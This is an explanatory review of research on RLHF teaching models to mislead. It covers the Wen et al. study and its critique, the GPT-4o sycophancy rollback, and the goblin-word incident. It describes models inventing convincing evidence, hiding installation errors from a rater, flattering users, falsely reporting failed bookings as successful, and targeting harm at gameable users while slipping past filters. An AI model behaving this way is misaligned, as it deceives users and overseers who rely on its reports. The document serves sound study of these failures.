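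- **Correctness** is the share of outputs that are right.
- **Approval** is the share that evaluators judge to be right.
- **Evaluation error** is the share that evaluators misjudge, in either direction.
- **False positive rate** is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve. The team calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

Approval can rise simply because the answers have improved, and a higher false positive rate can mean that evaluators have become more lenient in general, in which case they would also reject fewer correct answers. Evaluation error measures whether their judgement got worse overall.

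### Results before and after RLHF

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. On the reading questions, they also approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence.

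The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with a p-value of 0.049 and only ten evaluators. Laziness doesn't explain the rise in programming errors, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

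As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors convincing.

### How the errors got past people

On the reading questions, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found it more persuasive after RLHF. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The RLHF model chose the option that publishers would gain funds and supported it with made-up quotations about billions of dollars in benefits to national economies. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Even if the figures had been real, they would have been weak evidence about publishers' income because they concerned whole economies.

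The earlier model's arguments also revealed its errors more often. Some supported one option at the start and the other by the end. After RLHF, the arguments supported one option throughout, and their faulty reasoning about cause and effect was subtler.

In programming, the RLHF model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator tried, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. On one problem, the RLHF model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator saw at once that it was wrong. The RLHF model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators found them hard to read and relied on tests. They contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

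Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests and exploit them. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that hurried people try simple inputs, so the model was rewarded for handling those.

### Faults in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they had planned to build on the experiment. They ran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the main training result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's fine-tuned starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. These results made them suspicious, so they went through the code.

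They found that the reward models never received the passage and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the passage, a reward model has almost no way to distinguish a true claim about the story from a false one, but it can still give higher scores to arguments that sound right. The policy therefore loses no reward for inventing a quotation.

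The policy did not receive the whole passage either, because the code cut passages off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. GPT-4o chose the correct option over 90% of the time when given the full passages, so it was a reasonable judge of this. A policy that usually can't work out the answer can only guess, and it can then raise its reward by defending the guess well.

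In the control run, rewarding true correctness raised correctness on the reading questions, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this argument. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy must have learned from the few that contained enough information to answer the question, or from clues in the answer options.

The code for the programming task had a milder form of the flaw. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the limit may have favoured dense code, which is harder for people to read.

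### The re-run with whole passages

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, making three changes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can't take in long passages, with Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts to make the policy reason before answering and to give the reward model clearer instructions for judging the argument.

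The reward rose again, but this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72% (36% to 70% in the appendix). In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

To separate the effect of the passages from that of the other changes, they shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full passages.

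The team also reports no reward hacking in this run, but that depends on the definition. They count a run as reward hacking if reward rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues describe it as a large gain in reward without a gain in correctness, and a run could still fit that description if its accuracy stayed near chance.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, retrain with the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming model. They accept that, in theory, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. They doubt whether this experiment shows how strongly the incentive operates in standard training on paid raters' judgements.

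### The reply and what remains

The original team replied that the limits on the reward models were part of the design. It hid the passage from the reward model to simulate a rater with too little time to check a long article. The data for the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study of AI debate, whose judges had not seen the full passage either. The team added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. Nobody had prompted the models to deceive or shown them deceptive examples, so the team still regards the result as unintended.

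Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the debate study had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were real. They also object that the paper never mentions these choices. A table in its appendix does omit the passage from the reward models' inputs, but it omits it from the policy's inputs too, so a reader could not have learned much from it.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Hiding the passage from the reward model is a crude but recognisable way to simulate a hurried rater, but hiding most of it from the policy doesn't simulate any weakness in human judgement. It also removes the easiest way to earn approval, which is to answer correctly.

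The human measurements are still valid because the faults were in the training, not the evaluation. People who had the passage approved many more wrong answers after this training than before it. A policy can therefore learn to convince people by optimising an automatic reward, even though no one involved in the training wanted it to. The result doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

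The re-run also leaves a question open, because a more accurate model could still make its remaining errors more convincing. Suppose that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the re-run, and the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from 24% to 20%. Users would accept fewer errors overall but would be worse at catching the ones that remained.

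The programming result has held up better under criticism than the reading result. Some problem descriptions were cut off, but most were complete, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs explained most of the effect. The programming result is still based on ten evaluators and a hand-made reward.

### A rater who sees only the log

A reward model without the passage is an extreme case of evaluation with partial information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. Their rater compares two records of events, forms a belief about what probably happened in each and chooses the one with the higher expected value. They assume that the rater is otherwise close to ideal and that the developer has unlimited comparisons.

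Let J be the average true value of what a policy does, and J_obs the average value that the rater would assign after seeing the record. RLHF that ignores the missing information maximises J_obs. The two are related by

J_obs − J = (average overestimate) − (average underestimate)

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is truly best differ in both J and J_obs, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better than it is, and the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that at least one must occur if the same events always produce the same record. "Deceptive" here means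 only that training systematically produces false beliefs, and doesn't imply intent.

In their simplest example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success brings the total to 11 and failure to −4. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, and a failure hidden this way brings the total to −5. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the driver or it hid a failure.

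Suppose the installation works half the time, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely when the log is silent. The rater then values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What the assistant does next | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks best to the rater, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. The rater already treats a silent log as bad news, but it still looks better than a visible failure, at −2 compared with −4. Hiding errors stops looking better only when the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than five-sixths likely.

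More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater's suspicion is 90%.

| What the assistant does next | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs, errors shown | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs, errors hidden | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The assistant should stop, but stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater now reads as a probable cover-up. RLHF therefore favours a visible attempt that will probably fail, because it proves that the assistant has hidden nothing. Lang and colleagues compare this behaviour, called overjustification, to that of a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

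The theorem shows that careful raters and unlimited data aren't enough if the raters can't see what matters. The same argument applies to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons. The theorem doesn't predict how large either effect will be in a real assistant.

### Helping the evaluator

One reply is that evaluators can be given help. CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, is a language model that writes critiques of code to help people find bugs. Other researchers have tried having models generate test cases, break a task into smaller parts or debate each other in front of a judge. But Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work had not tested whether the help catches subtle, misleading errors. Training a critic on ratings of its critiques can also reward it for sounding convincing.

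They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect incorrect programs. It did little better than guessing on programs the model wrote after RLHF, although the method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

In small simulations, Lang and colleagues tried correcting for what the rater couldn't see by giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs on seeing each log. This produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. It did not fix the first example above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not errors were switched off, so nobody can tell from the ratings which the rater would prefer. The method also requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which nobody knows in practice.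 They suggest that developers could instead combine many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information.

More recently, Chandna and colleagues tested a better-informed judge in their re-run, although the judge was a reward model. Giving the reward model the passage may have helped a good deal, but the policy received the full passage at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A direct test of assistance would give human evaluators a critic's notes on answers from a model trained with RLHF, and measure whether they approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

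## Flattery and user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

People sometimes approve wrong answers because they can't check them. They also approve answers that agree with them, and this matters more when the rater is the user, who is often judging an answer about their own beliefs, work or behaviour. Fitting an answer to what the user wants to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Researchers had described the risk a year and a half earlier.

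### What researchers knew by 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also often went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked directly.

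Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human choices. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more polite. They then fitted a formula to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

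Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the strength of that feature's effect. An α of 0.24 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect of any single feature. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an assertive tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

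In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a correct answer with a sycophantic one, which they made as convincing as they could through best-of-n sampling with 4,096 attempts. When the correct answer only contradicted the user, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time, partly because it favoured answers that included an explanation. When the correct answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time.

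Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with a correct explanation. They usually chose the explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because these workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, the experiment shows how well an outsider resists a persuasive falsehood, but doesn't capture any effect of the pleasure users take in being told they are right.

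Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n with up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's wrong attribution. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model came to repeat wrong attributions and give slanted feedback more often. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. Sharma and colleagues also added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored. Best-of-n then picked less sycophantic answers, so the reward model could often identify the better answer but ordinarily gave truth too little weight.

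### The update and its rollback

By April 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's second post on the incident, describes how the company makes these updates. It fine-tunes the model on demonstrations from people or existing models, and uses reinforcement learning with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Teams test many small changes separately, then merge them into one candidate model.

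The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings cost nothing to collect and come from the product's own users. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated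 their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison called this post "relatively thin". The second post, of 2 May, is more detailed and more cautious about the cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

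A small change of weights can have a large effect. In an invented example, the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 2. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.7 points. If the primary signal has 60%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points. If the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers and β is 0.2, the model that maximises the RLHF objective flatters in under 1% of its answers in the first case and 40% in the second.

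OpenAI did not publish the model's weights or an experiment that removed the update's changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can check how much of the shift toward flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The popular explanation that thumbs-up clicks caused the flattery is plausible, but it goes further than what OpenAI said.

### Why the checks passed it

The update went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test to compare the new model with the old one, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it.

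The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so the thumbs-up rate was likely to rise whether or not the answers had improved. A higher rate therefore could not show that users' approval was misleading.

The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model at length before launch in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics and launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

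OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues had published tests for it in 2023.

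OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let users choose from several default personalities, which later included one called "Nerdy".

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing answers, and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. (The paper writes β for the inverse of this β.) In the ideal policy,

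share that endorse = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The share of answers that endorse the belief rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers endorse the belief, and that every endorsing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one. Training raises the share to 29% when β is 1 and to 75% when β is 0.2. If the starting model were more confident in its own answer and endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the share at β = 0.2 would be 11%.

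Average scores alone do not determine whether training makes endorsing answers more common, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, while nine in ten endorsing answers score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 3. Endorsing answers then average only 0.3. Light optimisation, with β at 2, lowers their share from 20% to 17%. Stronger optimisation, with β at 0.5, raises it to 58%, and nearly all of these are the charming answers. A developer who tested only light optimisation would conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy. Something similar may have contributed to Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, though their experiments also differed in prompts and starting models.

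Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the raters. They consider comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one, and average the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer. The average reward favours endorsement only if this average is positive, which winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee. If an endorsing answer beats nine in ten corrections 60% of the time but beats the tenth only 1% of the time, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds is slightly negative and the average reward favours correction. These results assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' choices.

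The team tested how often real reward models favour endorsement by adding a wrong belief or a challenge from the user to factual questions, then generating 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the question, which accounts for much of the confusion about whether preference training causes it.

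Shapira and colleagues also suggest that raters may choose an endorsing answer because they hold the same false belief as the user. If so, the bias should be strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts, as they do when they click a thumb in ChatGPT, because independent raters would share the user's mistake only some of the time. The researchers have not tested this.

### How much raters favour agreement

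The evidence on human preferences is weaker than is often claimed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work often counted all agreement as sycophancy, although a good assistant should agree with a user who is right. The team, mostly at Meta, built an AI grader that first judges whether a user's claim is valid and then how far an answer endorses it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges in 92% of 299 test cases.

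They applied it to three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had sampled, the raters were crowd-workers playing the part of users. The Chatbot Arena votes came from visitors judging answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment used raters from five countries to capture differences in values. Each margin below is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

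| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

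Overall, raters have a small preference for agreement, and much of it involves claims that deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

The last row is a reason for caution about that conclusion. Chatbot Arena visitors who were wrong about a moral or personal matter show the largest margin of any type of claim the paper reports. Their votes are the most like a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. The votes fit the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and the grader had to decide which moral claims were invalid.

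A weak preference can also have a strong effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. If a reward model learned this as a general bonus for agreement, the RLHF solution with β = 0.2 would raise the share of agreeable answers from 20% to 60%. A good reward model would learn to reward agreement only where it is deserved, but reward models have exaggerated people's mild preferences for length and jargon.

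Some deference to users appears before any preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from pretraining to release, on multiple-choice questions. They separated two quantities that earlier studies had mixed together. The gap is the model's lead for its own answer over the user's suggestion, in log-odds, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A pretrained model with a gap of 1 switches under a push of 2, while its fine-tuned successor with a gap of 5 keeps its answer under a push of 4, even though the suggestion influenced it twice as much.

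By this measure, every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But pretrained models largely kept their answers when the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained original, even when the two had been equally certain. The further training included imitation of demonstrations as well as preference training, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to human raters.

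### Behaviour aimed at the users who reward it

Five months before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their method suits such data because it needs only answers marked good or bad, not pairs of answers to compare. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its answers on the users' behalf, and the model was trained on the results. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

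The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, users described a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and approved of answers that encouraged it. Within a few rounds the model was giving such answers. In another, the model tried to book a flight with a tool that always failed, and users who heard about the failure tended to respond badly. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded and to discourage users from taking the trip. The other two kinds were about political opinions and about whether to try something harmful for the first time.

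Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful answers. When just 2% of users were gameable, the model encouraged their drug use and behaved properly with the rest. It could tell them apart by traits in the user description that came with each conversation, even when the description did not call the user gullible.

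This is because a policy can behave differently for every prompt. Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan earns 1 point from the gameable 2% of users and loses 1 point with everyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, encouraging the plan loses 0.96 points on average, so training suppresses that behaviour. But a model that can tell them apart gains by encouraging only the 2%, however few they are. An A/B test would then show approval rising slightly, because a few users are happier and the others notice no change.

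Before each round of training, Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful, even if the user had approved. They tested versions of the filter based on a general instruction, written principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the conversations about temptations and politics, the filter caught most of the bad examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

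Mixing in standard safety data did less, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It improved the model's scores on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer. Without the safety data, training had often left those scores unchanged, although both sycophancy tests came from Sharma and colleagues. Such tests might still have caught the GPT-4o update, whose flattery was broad enough to become obvious within days, but selective behaviour would be much harder to find.

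The experiment shows what training on user approval can teach a model, but not how often this happens in a real product. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, described one of the four as unrealistic, and used no real users. A commercial reward would also include other signals, as OpenAI's does. The researchers' argument depends on the 2% result, which requires only a few real users to give this sort of feedback. A model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it has to find behaviour that raters in general reward, whereas ChatGPT can learn a lot about a user from its memory and the conversation.

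### Users who prefer the answer that harms them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with human participants for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first compared the responses of 11 leading models with human judgements of what users said they had done. The models affirmed the users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when a user described deception or something illegal. The Decoder describes a case in which a user asked whether it was wrong to have left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

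Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how sycophantic answers affect people in conflict with someone. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship, and more convinced that they were right. Still, they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

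One limit of these results is that Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions but not their later behaviour. Unwillingness to apologise is also only a problem if the person owed an apology, which outsiders can't always judge from one side of a story. Replies on Reddit may be harsher than a friend's, so they are a debatable standard for how often a model should affirm someone.

Even so, the same answers in the experiments raised approval and, on a reasonable view, left people worse off, so the problem is more than noise in approval as a measure of benefit. This is a clear case of rater error. The user also rates the answer immediately, before it has had any consequences, and the friend or partner on the other side of the quarrel does not rate it.

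OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction deals with only part of this. It would discourage flattery that users grow tired of, as many evidently did in April 2025, but not flattery they continue to enjoy, and Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to come back. Measures of use can fail in the same way. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI use, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusion. A developer who counted long conversations as success would have rewarded those answers.

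### The case for warmth

Some friendly answers are appropriate. A person who describes a bereavement wants acknowledgement, and a person whose plan is sound deserves to hear that it is. *Characterizing the spiral* also cites evidence that people who talk to AI about their mental health experience kind, validating replies as positive. When users reward answers like these, they are reporting a real benefit. Users are also adults who choose what to read, and a company should have a good reason for overriding their preferences with its own judgement.

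The strongest reason applies to endorsing claims, not to tone. An assistant can tell a user that a quarrel sounds painful and still say that the other person has a point. But one thumbs-up covers both the sympathy and the judgement of who is right, so training on it rewards them together. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

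Their own work shows how this could happen with an AI judge in place of users. They picked 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour agreement, and wrote them into grading rubrics. A small model trained on rubrics that stressed these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that played them down. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had selected the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Warmth does not seem to lead inevitably to false agreement, but developers who ask for warmth should check whether the model agrees when it shouldn't.

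OpenAI's response included letting each user choose a personality, which respects differences in taste, but personalisation also carries a risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A conversation that revealed a different person's character also raised such agreement, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it.

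Penalising agreement in general would be the opposite mistake, because it would teach a model to argue with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty, subtracted only when an answer endorses a false belief and just large enough to keep endorsement at the starting model's level. In the earlier example, where endorsing answers all score half a point too much, the penalty is half a point. They prove that, of all the policies that keep endorsement at the starting model's level, theirs stays closest to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce. They have not trained a model with this penalty, though Papadatos and Freedman had reduced sycophancy with a similar one under best-of-n. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Someone must also decide which beliefs are false, which is feasible for trivia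 questions, but in a quarrel between two people the developer has only the user's account.

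## Creature words in ChatGPT: from a reward signal into the fine-tuning data

OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors unprompted, a stranger but less harmful failure than the flattery of April 2025. In *Where the goblins came from*, a post of 29 April 2026, OpenAI traced the habit partly to a reward it had used to train the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that ChatGPT users could choose. It also found the same words in the demonstrations for a later model.

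### From a complaint to a clue

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The 175% rise made the word "goblin" 2.75 times as common, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned goblins before, fewer than three in 10,000 would have done so afterwards. OpenAI did not find the rise especially alarming at the time.

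A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI analysed the mentions again and found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

This doesn't prove that training was the cause. The personality's system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language, which might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. But an unchanged prompt would not explain why the rate rose from one model to the next, and a third of the mentions came from answers written without that prompt.

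### The reward audit

OpenAI's researchers then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. They checked which ones each reward signal scored higher.

Comparing answers to the same task avoids mistaking a difference between tasks for an effect of a word. Suppose that jokes score 8 points on average and tax advice scores 5, and that goblins appear mostly in jokes. If all the answers were pooled, those with goblins would score higher on average even if the word had no effect on the reward. Comparing only jokes would remove that difference.

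The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage or the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent and the reward were equally likely to score either kind of answer higher, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1.3% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because OpenAI examined more than one signal and reported the most striking.

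The audit also doesn't show whether the reward favoured creature words themselves or the playfulness that probably accompanies them, which OpenAI wanted from this personality. Testing rewrites that remove only the creature, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues made for jargon and lists, would separate the two explanations. Either preference would make the word "goblin" more common, but the repair depends on which one is responsible. If the reward favours playfulness in general, a model trained not to mention goblins may mention raccoons instead.

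It is also unclear what part human raters played. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the reward to high rankings from human evaluators, and some commentators had already guessed that a few raters loved goblins. OpenAI does not mention raters in its account. The reward could have come from a model trained on people's choices, or from an AI judge given a description of the personality. Nobody outside the company knows which, so they can't tell whether this was rater error or reward-model error.

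### Spread beyond the personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. The exact solution to the RLHF objective sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, so the habit would have stayed under that prompt. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

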